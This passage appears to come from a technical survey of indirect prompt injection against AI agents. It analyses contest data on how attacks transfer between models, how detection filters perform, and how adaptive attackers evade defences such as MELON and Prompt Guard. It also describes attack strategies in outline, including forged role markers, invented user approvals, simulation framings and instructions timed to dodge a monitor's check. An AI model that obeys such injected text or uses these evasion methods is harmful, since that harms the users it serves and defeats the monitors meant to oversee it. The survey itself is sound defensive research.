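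ARGUS also audits only actions that change something. It could stop an agent from paying the wrong account, but it wouldn't check a summary that gives the user the wrong day for the water shut-off. The model itself has to resist attacks that cause errors like that. LocalAlign, a method developed by Gong and colleagues, trains a model on near-target attacks so that it learns to reject them even when the requested answer looks legitimate.

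## Transfer across settings and across models

An attacker may want to reuse an injection in a different document or on a different model. Universality is how well one injection works across different carriers and tasks, and transferability is how well an injection made for one model works on another.

Suppose an attacker has two passages that both ask for the user's bank statement. One uses forged role markers in the format of model 1 and could go in any document. The other says that the building manager needs the statement before Thursday's water shut-off. The attacker tries each passage in the water notice and in an invoice, on two models:

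| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Water notice | Both work | Only the passage about Thursday works |
| Invoice | Only the forged markers work | Neither works |

The forged markers are universal but don't transfer to other models, and the reverse is true of the passage about Thursday. Real results are success rates, which rarely divide this clearly, but the example shows why a test has to change one thing at a time. If an attack fails in a new document on a new model, we can't tell which change stopped it.

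### The agent red-teaming competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their deployment rules, across 22 models and 44 scenarios. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Gray Swan reports that the success rate ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model. Participants could message the agent directly or plant text in something it read, so only some of these results concern indirect injection.

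Most of the attacks were highly tailored to one behaviour (the specific violation the attacker wanted) and one model. But Zou said in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, that 15 to 50% of attacks worked on other models.

A minority worked much more widely after small edits. One template, in which the attacker had to replace only the request, produced violations for 58% of the behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 33% on each of Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. These models are fairly old, and the list doesn't include the contest's more robust ones.

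### Finding clusters by text similarity

Nobody could compare 60,000 attacks by hand, so the organisers used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, with similar texts getting similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors **u** and **v** is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(**u**, **v**) = **u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each successful single-turn attack, the program found the 100 nearest neighbours. It linked two attacks if their similarity was above 0.9 and they targeted different behaviours. Any group of attacks joined by links, directly or through others, formed a cluster.

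A cluster can contain texts that aren't very alike, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up together even when A and C would fail the similarity test. The paper therefore also checks the average similarity within each cluster. The method probably misses some short templates too, because changing the request in a two-line template changes most of the text and moves the vector much more than it would in a long template.

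Clusters also matter when counting attacks, because a large collection of successful attacks may contain far fewer ideas than texts. Zorz (2026) warns of this in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a report on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

### The indirect-injection competition

Gray Swan's next large contest, held in late 2025, tested only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools (18), coding agents (15) and agents that operate a computer through its screen (8). To succeed, an attack had to cause a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer.

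Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attacks and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers chose actions related to the user's task. For example, participants had to make an agent that was checking for urgent email mark a message about a contract deadline as read. So the attacker's goal always fit the context, even when the wording was a stock template.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The denominator includes attempts that participants never submitted for judging. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus in 13, not counting four scenarios from a pilot round.

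Dziemian and colleagues looked for universal attacks with the same similarity method, but lowered the threshold to 0.8 and required a cluster to span at least three scenarios. They found five:

| What the template does | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the conversation as a simulation with its own controls | 21 | 9 | 63 | 0.920 |
| Imitates a formal document that replaces the usual guidelines | 8 | 5 | 11 | 0.829 |
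| Uses visual formatting to present high-priority rules | 7 | 6 | 18 | 0.833 |
| Assigns the model an invented ethical mode | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.991 |
| Starts with harmless content, then adds commands | 3 | 9 | 19 | 0.845 |

The largest cluster contains 63 attacks but excludes failed attempts, so its size isn't a success rate. Those attacks can account for at most a third of the 189 possible pairings of 21 scenarios with nine models. The five clusters together contain 117 attacks, about 4% of the 2,679 in the benchmark that Dziemian and colleagues built from the contest.

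Each of the first four clusters was the work of a single participant. Such a cluster partly reflects persistence, because an equally good template used only once would not form one. The fifth cluster had nine contributors and reached as many models as the largest one but only three scenarios, much like the passage about Thursday in the example above. Its attacks may resemble each other partly because they share harmless material suited to those scenarios, such as a job application.

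### Rerunning the successful attacks

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. They ran each attack once on every model that could handle it, including two that weren't in the contest. The document and the user's task stayed the same, so this tests transferability, not universality.

| Model the attacks had already broken | Attacks | Success on other models |
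|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% on Opus, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | None on Opus, 1% on Sonnet, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Across the whole set, 53% of the attacks worked on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus. The Opus figure is inflated because the set includes the 44 attacks that had already worked on Opus. At least half of those worked again, so at most about 45 of the other 2,635 attacks succeeded, or 1.7%.

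The same asymmetry appeared in the spring 2025 contest, with a different set of models. CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, helped analyse the indirect-injection data, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports this asymmetry as a main finding. Attacks that break robust models tend to work on weaker ones, but the reverse is seldom true.

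### Why attacks on robust models transfer better

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler tricks. This may be true, but the asymmetry would also appear if every attack exploited the same weakness and some were more effective.

For example, suppose participants write 100 attacks, of which 10 are strong and 90 are ordinary. A strong attack works 50% of the time on a robust model and 90% of the time on a vulnerable one. An ordinary attack never works on the robust model and works 40% of the time on the vulnerable one. The robust model yields five successes, all of them strong attacks, and 90% of those would work on the vulnerable model. The vulnerable model yields 45 successes, only nine of them strong, so about 10% would work on the robust model.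 The robust model filters out the ordinary attacks, but this doesn't tell us why the strong ones work better.

The choice of scenarios may also bias the comparison. Participants broke Opus in only about a third of the scenarios, probably the easier ones. The 44 attacks that broke Opus were rerun in those same scenarios, where other models may also have been unusually weak, while the attacks from Gemini 2.5 Pro came from every scenario. Comparing attacks from different source models within a single scenario would remove this problem, but each scenario would have very few of the 44 Opus attacks.

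The small number of attacks also makes the individual rates imprecise. If the 44 attacks were independent, a measured rate of 44% would have a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the contest's activity, and several of the 44 attacks may be versions of one idea. But the results for Sonnet, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are based on many more attacks and follow the same pattern, so the asymmetry doesn't depend on Opus.

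Participants could also carry ideas between models, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated transfer. A participant might develop an attack on an easy model and see it work on two more before trying it on Opus. If it succeeded, it would enter the data as an Opus attack that transfers, although the participant already knew it worked on the other models. Similarly, an attack that had already failed on Opus could enter the data as a Qwen3 VL attack. The order in which each participant tried the models would help show how often this happened.

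Chance explains some of the failures. Many attacks didn't work again even on the model they had originally broken, and each was rerun only once per model. If an attack has a 60% chance of working again on its source model, a 50% success rate on another model is only a small drop. Attacks that originally broke Opus succeeded 44% of the time on the model where they did worst, and this should be compared with their success rate when rerun on Opus, not with 100%.

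Participants had seen the conversation and the required action. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack, since a real attacker would have to find out much of this first. The same advantage applies to the transfer rates, because an attack moved from Opus to GPT-5 still fitted the document and named the right action. The 44 to 81% rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker who has to guess either one would succeed.

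The evidence supports the asymmetry well, but not the explanation based on deeper weaknesses. There is some evidence that models have different weaknesses, rather than the same weakness to different degrees. In the spring 2025 contest, models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. In the indirect-injection contest, some of the strategies that did best on open-weight models ranked much lower overall.

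### Later rounds and current models

All 13 models in the 2026 paper date from 2025, and the results may age quickly. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro, which no participant had attacked, was one of two models added for the rerun.

Gray Swan has continued the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week bug bounty for attacks on commercial agents. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the October relaunch offered $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 for the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

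The attacks collected in these contests now serve as tests for new models. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, describes a benchmark of 1,130 widely applicable attacks in 28 scenarios, which replaced the one from the spring 2025 contest after Claude models had nearly saturated it. On Claude Opus 5, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% on Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect injection. These low rates show that existing attacks transfer poorly to the newest Claude models, though a participant writing new attacks for those models could do better.

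Reflection's own tests show how unevenly a context-agnostic template transfers. The company ran AgentDojo's standard template, with its wording unchanged, on 11 open-weight models. It used 949 cases based on AgentDojo and 560 based on AgentDyn, with no defensive instructions in the prompt. These are six of the models:

| Model | AgentDojo cases | AgentDyn cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
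| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 45.4% |

Although the template contains almost nothing specific to the document or the task, its success rate fell from 17.9% to zero between two versions of DeepSeek's model. The most likely reason is that developers now train against this template or similar ones, since it has been public since 2024. Being generic doesn't make an injection transferable, and a widely reused text is easy to train against. On Muse Glimmer, the same template's success rate was more than five times as high in one set of tasks as in the other, which is a smaller reason to doubt that it works universally.

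### Triggers found by search

Triggers found by gradient search behave differently from the attacks people wrote in the contests. The main early study, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), tested jailbreaks instead of injections, on models that are now outdated. Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023 that a trigger found on one or more open models could work on others, including commercial ones. Meade and colleagues repeated the search and tried the triggers on 13 open models.

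Triggers transferred inconsistently between models. Those made on Vicuna and Guanaco models worked on a few others but had no effect on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B or one version of Starling-7B. All three had been through preference training, where a model learns to favour better answers over worse ones. Triggers didn't even transfer between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, in either direction.

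However, many triggers were universal in the sense that they worked with new requests. When Meade and colleagues optimised a trigger on a model whose safety training consisted only of imitating good answers, it usually worked on harmful requests from five datasets that the search hadn't used. The two findings are compatible, because the paper's title uses "universal" to mean what this report calls transferability.

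The study also casts some doubt on the idea that an attack that breaks a robust model will transfer to others. Meade and colleagues searched for triggers on the six preference-trained models, singly and in pairs, and none of the nine combinations produced triggers that transferred consistently. But many of these triggers barely worked even on the models used to find them. On Llama-2-13B, they raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points, so there were few successful attacks to transfer.

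Similarly, Johnson and colleagues' more recent injection triggers for a web agent worked across user goals but failed on two other models. Gradient search adjusts each token to suit one model's weights, and another model has different weights and may split the text into different tokens. Contest participants see only the agent's response and have to find text that makes sense as language, which other models have also learned.

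### Which kind of tailoring reduces transfer

In the notation used earlier, an injection is *x* = *A*(*g*, *k*, *m*, *d*), where *k* is what the attacker knows about the context and *m* is the model. Moving the injection to another model changes *m* but not *k*. The notice is still about Thursday's water shutoff, and the user still wants a summary. So there is no obvious reason why tailoring the injection to the notice should make it fail on the second model.

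Context-aware attacks have transferred across models in several tests. The contest attacks that broke Opus had goals fitted to their scenarios, and they transferred well. The attacker in *TopicAttack* didn't know the model, but the injections still worked on two undefended Llama models and GPT-4o. In Gong and colleagues' tests, incorrect near-targets succeeded more often than unrelated goals on all seven models. Kimi K3, which never followed AgentDojo's template in Reflection's AgentDojo cases, followed 36.2% of those incorrect targets within three attempts. The tasks were different, so the gap doesn't measure what tailoring adds, but the template clearly had the transfer problem, not the context-aware attack. ContextLure also kept its small lead over ChatInject on all four AgentDojo models compared.

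Fitting the text to the model more often reduces transfer. Forged markers work less well the more the target's format differs from the one they copy, and gradient-searched triggers often stop working altogether on other models. Reflection similarly urges caution about an automated attacker's results on other models, because the attacker learned by attacking Claude models.

An attack developed on one model can still transfer to others. Participants refined their attacks on Opus by watching how it responded, and those attacks transferred better than any others in the contest. Transfer seems to depend on whether the finished text relies on something peculiar to the model, such as its markers or tokens, or on something many models share.

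The benefit of tailoring an injection to its context can also fail to carry over from one model to another. Under SecAlign, *TopicAttack*'s injections usually worked on Llama-3.1-8B but almost never on Llama-3-8B. The template did badly on both, so tailoring gained a great deal on the first model and almost nothing on the second. Tailoring did not, however, make transfer worse than it would have been with a template.

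On current evidence, injections fail to transfer between models mostly because they depend on a particular model, while fitting them to a context mainly reduces their universality. Neither competition tested this directly, because participants chose how much to tailor their attacks to the model and to the context. A direct test would give writers the same scenarios and goals, have them write one generic and one fitted injection for each before seeing any model's response, and run both on every model. The writers could then revise both versions against a single model, and rerunning them on the other models would show how much transfer each had lost.

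## Detection and filtering

Many applications check incoming text with a filter before a model acts on it. These filters tend to catch templates more easily than context-aware injections, because templates repeat and context-aware injections resemble ordinary content. How far this holds depends on what the filter looks for and how often its operator can tolerate a false alarm.

A filter's detection rate is the share of injections it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless documents it flags. Most filters give each text a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which a text is flagged. A lower threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text.

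### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is high

Suppose a company's assistants read 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 contain an injection. A filter that detects 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would catch 99 injections and flag 9,999 clean documents. Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged documents would contain an injection.

If π is the share of documents with an injection, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

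π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

A detector that caught every injection would find only one more and would still raise the 9,999 false alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Injections may be rarer than this on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about 10 per million. At that rate, the same filter would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every injection it caught. But the scan counted only the injections it recognised, and the share could be much higher in the mailbox of someone an attacker has targeted.

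Small tests can't show that a filter is good enough for this job. A filter that flags none of 300 harmless documents could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

### Known phrases and improbable text

The simplest filter searches for phrases from earlier attacks. It should catch a common override, but a passage written for one notice about water contains no such phrase to match. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible blocklist, which the contest organisers used in the second round to stop people resubmitting attacks from the first. It compared emails with the earlier attacks sentence by sentence and also blocked close paraphrases. The organisers changed several other defences at the same time, and the paper gives no separate detection rate for the blocklist.

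The submissions vary so much that a blocklist would probably miss many of them. When the organisers grouped the contest's 208,095 distinct submissions by wording, one method produced 198 groups but left out 92,615 submissions (45%) because they weren't similar enough to any group.

Another early approach flags text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. This should catch triggers from a gradient search, which contain stray brackets and broken words. But handwritten templates are mostly ordinary English, and wording tailored to the context can be even more predictable, as measurements in *TopicAttack* showed. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites later analysis that found perplexity filters often had limited effect. Harmless documents can also contain improbable text, such as computer code or lists of part numbers.

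### Learned signs of injection

A classifier learns to detect injections from examples. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. It should recognise a new template that resembles those attacks. But its only input is the text being checked, so it can't determine whether the user asked for the action described in that text.

Jia and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 on tool results written by GPT-4o for eight kinds of application, such as shopping and coding. Half of the results contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's task. Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms, but it missed between 70% and 100% of the conflicting instructions, depending on the application. Detectors look more effective against much simpler attacks, such as those in AgentDojo, where a small classifier cut the attack success rate to 8%.

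An attacker can make even a template hard to detect by optimising a reusable trigger against a classifier, as Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) showed in *TROPT* with Prompt Guard 2. The trigger is still context-agnostic, because the attacker can attach it to many different injections.

### Filters in the LLMail-Inject contest

LLMail-Inject provides a harder test, because people wrote the attacks while trying to beat the filters. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant. The goal was usually to make the assistant send a short confirmation to an outside address. One level also required stealing a profit forecast from another email.

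The organisers told participants how each level and defence worked, but withheld the operator's instructions and the exact name of the email tool. Participants couldn't see the assistant's answer, but after each submission they learned which stages it had passed.

Three kinds of filter took part. A Microsoft classifier read only the email's text. TaskTracker compared a model's internal state before and after it read the email, to detect a drift away from the user's task. The third was a language model prompted to act as a judge and flag injections. After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the filters on every submission that had made the assistant call its email tool, 25,323 from the first round and 3,688 from the second. These are the detection rates:

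| Filter | First-round attacks | Second-round attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker using Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker using Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

None of these filters flagged any of the 300 harmless synthetic emails used to calibrate them. That sample is small enough that the filters could still raise thousands of false alarms in a million documents.

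The text classifier probably did worst because many of the attacks read like everyday email. One successful attack was a chatty note that asked whether the reader had remembered to send a confirmation and offered pizza and beer as thanks. A real colleague could have written the same note, so a filter that checks only the text can't block it without also blocking genuine requests.

Teams could still beat the judge despite its 99.4%. Many of the attacks in the table were aimed at other defences, and participants could keep trying. In the data-theft level with GPT-4o-mini, 32% of the teams that attacked the judge eventually beat it, compared with 60% for the text classifier and 17% for all the defences together. Across the first round, teams that beat the judge averaged 506 submissions before their first success, and teams that beat the classifier averaged 89. A better filter made success slower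 and less common, which matters more against an attacker who gets few attempts.

### Removing or rewriting instructions

Some filters try to clean a document instead of blocking it. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions so the agent can continue with the rest. It should work best when the injection is easy to separate from the carrier, as most templates are. If an attacker has only changed Thursday to Friday in the water notice, there is no instruction to remove.

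*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks succeeded with PromptArmor in place, rather than how often PromptArmor detected them. On a benchmark for web agents, PromptArmor cut the success rate from 31% to 8%. When a small Qwen model had to summarize long government reports, the rate for plain requests fell only from 86% to 85%. PromptArmor has to find an injection before it can remove it, and the length of the reports may have made this harder.

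A filter can also paraphrase everything before the agent reads it. This should damage triggers and forged markers, which depend on exact characters, but a faithful paraphrase would preserve an injected request, such as one for a bank statement. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model reword successful contest emails for two new goals. The reworded attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 28% and 45% of the time, compared with 58% for the originals. The rewording was meant to keep the attacks working, so these results don't measure how well paraphrasing works as a defence, but they suggest that attacks in ordinary language rarely depend on their exact words.

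### Conflict with the user's task

The filters best suited to context-aware injections compare the document with what the user wants. Many detectors treat any instruction in a document as suspicious, although a writing assistant should follow a grammar tool's advice to shorten a sentence. AlignSentinel therefore distinguishes between instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, and text with no relevant instructions.

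AlignSentinel detects conflicting instructions by reading a model's attention. It records how strongly the model connects each word in the document to the words of the user's request, across all the model's layers. The connection tends to be weaker when the document contains a conflicting instruction, and a small classifier learns this pattern. On the test where Prompt Guard 2 missed at least 70% of conflicting instructions, the better version of AlignSentinel missed no more than 2% on average and raised false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless text. DataSentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the document, then raises an alarm if the model doesn't repeat the word. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 48%, depending on the application.

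These results are excellent, but GPT-4o wrote both the training data and the test data. Error rates stayed low when Jia and colleagues tested the filter on kinds of application it hadn't been trained on, and on two benchmarks from other researchers. An attack designed to fool the filter raised the miss rate slightly, but the altered injections then succeeded much less often. The attack's search ran for only 50 steps, a tenth of the usual number for the method, so a longer search might do better.

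Near-target injections are also a problem for this approach. For example, an instruction to give Friday as the day of the shut-off doesn't obviously conflict with a request for a summary. The tests of AlignSentinel have no separate category for such attacks, so its detection rate for them is unknown.

AgentWatcher waits until the agent is about to act. It uses attention to find the few passages that most influenced the proposed action, and a second language model then checks them against the user's task and a list of written rules. Wang and colleagues compared it with other filters on AgentDojo's standard template, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

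| Filter | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 73% |
| PromptArmor | 14% | 73% |
| DataSentinel | 14% | 70% |
| Prompt Guard | 13% | 40% |
| PIGuard | 6% | 71% |
| AgentWatcher | 1% | 71% |

Prompt Guard's false alarms seem to have stopped the agent from completing almost half of the tasks it could otherwise do. AgentWatcher did far better, but the test used a well-known template, so it is weak evidence about tailored injections. On the harder tasks in AgentDyn, AgentWatcher stopped every attack and the agent completed 48.3% of its tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that helpful instructions can be inherently hard to distinguish from malicious ones.

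One of their suggested rules shows why. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the rule treats any instructions in that email as harmless. This prevents many false alarms, but it also exempts an attacker who controls the source the user named, such as a vendor whose invoice the user wants paid.

The AgentWatcher paper recommends running the detector only before risky actions, because each check takes about eight seconds. This also reduces false alarms. Suppose only 10,000 of the million documents lead to a risky action, and these include all 100 injections. A filter with 99% detection and 1% false alarms then catches 99 injections and wrongly flags only 99 documents. But the filter would never check a summary that gives the wrong day, because writing a summary isn't a risky action.

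### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested whether classifiers could detect an attack that relies entirely on a claim about the situation. They built 4,200 pairs of work emails, with the emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one pair about a supplier contract, the first email claims that company rules have already authorised the reader's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the second says only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither email contains the usual vocabulary of an injection.

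AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen email with a claim of authority than to a randomly chosen email without one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The original Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. With 8,400 emails, neither gap from 0.5 is likely to be luck. The original tended slightly to give the higher score to the email without the claim, and Prompt Guard 2 was only a little better than guessing.

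The classifiers had to spot claims of authority, which may be true, so this result doesn't mean that they missed half of a set of attacks. If the company has authorised the assistant, flagging the claim is a mistake. The labels also ignore the user's request, which determines whether a reply is appropriate. For example, the user has approved a reply if they asked the assistant to confirm receipt, but not if they asked only for a summary.

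The clause also had little effect on an agent's behaviour. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails with a claim of authority and 49.8% of those without one. SecAlign's version of the model did so more often, at 88.2% and 85.1%. So the emails labelled harmless were nearly as dangerous as the others. The experiment is good evidence that a filter needs the user's request as input, but weaker evidence about how many real attacks these classifiers would miss.

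### An attacker who revises the claim

In a second experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to attack an email assistant built on the same model. The user had not authorised the assistant to send anything. The attacker had the assistant's standing instructions, and after each failure it received feedback on which part of its story the assistant had rejected. In each of 150 scenarios, it could make three separate runs of up to 15 emails.

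The attacker, which had up to 45 attempts, succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. The original emails succeeded in 0.67%, or one scenario in 150. The attacker's first email worked 61.4% of the time, which suggests that much of the gain came from writing a better story at the outset. The revisions added the rest.

The attacker most often invented an earlier message of approval from the user and quoted it in the email thread. The assistant then treated the approval as the user's own. When the assistant objected that a detail was missing, the attacker added it to the invented message. The best emails also worked on other models without further changes. Of these emails, 92.6% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

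The 96.7% shows how well a false account of the situation can work on an agent that does know what the user asked for. It doesn't measure how often attacks get past the classifiers in the first experiment, because there was no filter between the attacker and the assistant.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain these attacks with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, whether it is right to pass on information depends on the norms of the situation. A norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it may be passed on. For example, an assistant may send a user's bank statement to her accountant if she has asked it to, but sending the same statement to her building manager would usually break a norm.

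Five questions can be asked about an agent's action: who made the request, who will receive the result, whose interests are at stake, what the agent would do, and who authorised it. An injection can work by supplying a false answer to one of these. Forged role markers misrepresent who made the request, and an invented message from the user misrepresents who authorised the action.

An attacker can also argue that the action is justified without changing the facts, for example by saying that an important client will leave if nobody replies. These arguments rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2. The automated attacker often broke its instructions and invented an agreement anyway, so the figure overstates how well argument alone worked.

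### The impossibility argument

From this theory they derive an argument that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking legitimate actions. It has three premises:

1. An attacker can assert any fact that would justify the action if it were true.
2. The agent can't check the fact before it has to decide.
3. An agent that refuses to act on such claims will also refuse when they are true.

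Suppose two situations look identical to the agent, but the claim is true in one and invented by an attacker in the other. The agent must then act with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1. An agent that carries out 10% of these attacks will block 90% of the matching legitimate requests.

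The proof applies only where the two situations are indistinguishable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that it doesn't establish that such pairs always exist, and that whether they do depends on what the agent can verify. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

An attacker can write any claim, but authenticating sources makes it harder to pass off a false claim as a real one. If the building's email system signs its messages, an assistant can disregard a request in the manager's name that has no valid signature. However, a signature only ties a claim to its source and doesn't prove that the claim is true. It wouldn't stop a dishonest vendor who signs a false invoice, or someone who has taken over the manager's account.

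The agent can also check some facts by asking the user. This would work well against the invented messages in the experiment, because the user knows whether she approved something. She is less likely to know whether a department head approved a colleague's refund. Each question also takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and a user who gets too many may start approving requests without reading them.

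Narrower permissions reduce the harm of refusing true claims. If a user wants only a summary, she loses little when the assistant declines to send a reply, even an appropriate one, because she can ask for it afterwards. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a version of this in 100 email threads, each containing one request that the user had authorised and another, for a message to an outsider, that she had not. Telling the agent that outside messages needed her approval cut the share of threads in which it sent one from 65% to 12% for GPT-5.2, from 34% to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 6% to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, nobody in the test tried to persuade the agents to break the rule, and such persuasion would be less likely to work against limits enforced by ordinary software.

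Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that signatures, questions and outside records can settle some cases, but argue that attackers can invent an unlimited range of situations while each check covers only a few. This argument is convincing for an agent that has to act alone on whatever it reads, but less so when a developer can decide which claims the agent may act on.

Whether the agent should act on claims that nobody can check depends on the stakes. Suppose that 1% of them are false, that acting on a true one saves the user $5, and that acting on a false one costs her $1,000. Acting on 100 claims would save $495 and lose $1,000, so the agent should refuse. If a false claim cost only $100, the agent should act.

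### Adapting to a defence and fitting a context

In the notation *x* = *A*(*g*, *k*, *m*, *d*), an attacker uses *k* to fit an injection to its context and *d* to adapt it to a defence. Studies of adaptive attacks often combine the two.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The attackers knew how the defences worked and could use a great deal of computing time, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed each of eight defences more than 50% of the time.

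Four of the 12 defences were filters. An automated search with access to each filter's verdict and confidence score succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. An attacker using this search can revise a text many times against the filter, so these rates aren't comparable with the success rate of a single email.

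The MELON results come closest to isolating how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON compares the agent's tool calls with those from a second run, in which a request for a summary replaces the user's task. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attacker's search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge. The informed attacker told the agent to ignore the malicious request if it was only writing a summary, so the suspicious tool call never appeared in the second run. This instruction depends on how MELON works but could be used in almost any document.

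Adapting attacks to Protect AI's detector made them fit their context better. In one successful attack, a note cited a company policy that required staff to delete a tracking file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. The note has none of the usual signs of an injection, and it makes sense mainly to an agent rescheduling a meeting. Nasr and colleagues point out that a detector could flag such text only by raising many more false alarms. An attacker who had studied the user's task might have written the same note without knowing about the detector.

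In LLMail-Inject, much of the adaptation had little to do with context. Participants encoded or reworded their requests far more often than the writers of benchmark templates did, and neither technique requires knowledge of the surrounding email. Damianakis and Psounis suggest that this works because detectors often handle only plain English, while the model can still read the disguised text. But their comparison combines every level and defence in the first round, so it can't show which filter led participants to disguise their requests.

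Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the contest attacks, unchanged, on a coding agent that was analysing a data file. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 58% in the original email setting. Some of the drop may reflect a poorer fit with the new task, but attacks that depended entirely on their original context would almost always have failed.

Disguising an injection to get past a filter can also make it less effective against the model. In the first round, 19% of the submissions that the defences detected got the assistant to call its email tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. A blunt command is easier for both the filter and the model to recognise as a command. Some of the undetected emails may have been too vague to work as attacks, so the gap doesn't measure how much less effective a disguise makes a given attack.

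The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether combining filters helps. Nasr and colleagues bypassed every combination they tried. In the second round of LLMail-Inject, no contestant bypassed all the defences together when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. The difference probably comes from what the attackers could see and how long they could search. Contestants learned only which stages an email had passed, and they had five weeks. Nasr and colleagues' automated search could follow a filter's confidence score from one attempt to the next, which a stranger emailing a company normally can't do.

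## Automated attackers that write an injection for each target

To tailor an injection by hand, an attacker has to read the text that will carry it, guess what the user will ask, and write something that suits both. A language model can do this in seconds, and a program can test the result and prompt the model for a better version as many times as the budget allows. Companies that build agents run such programs against their own products, partly to measure how vulnerable the agents are and partly to collect attacks for training.

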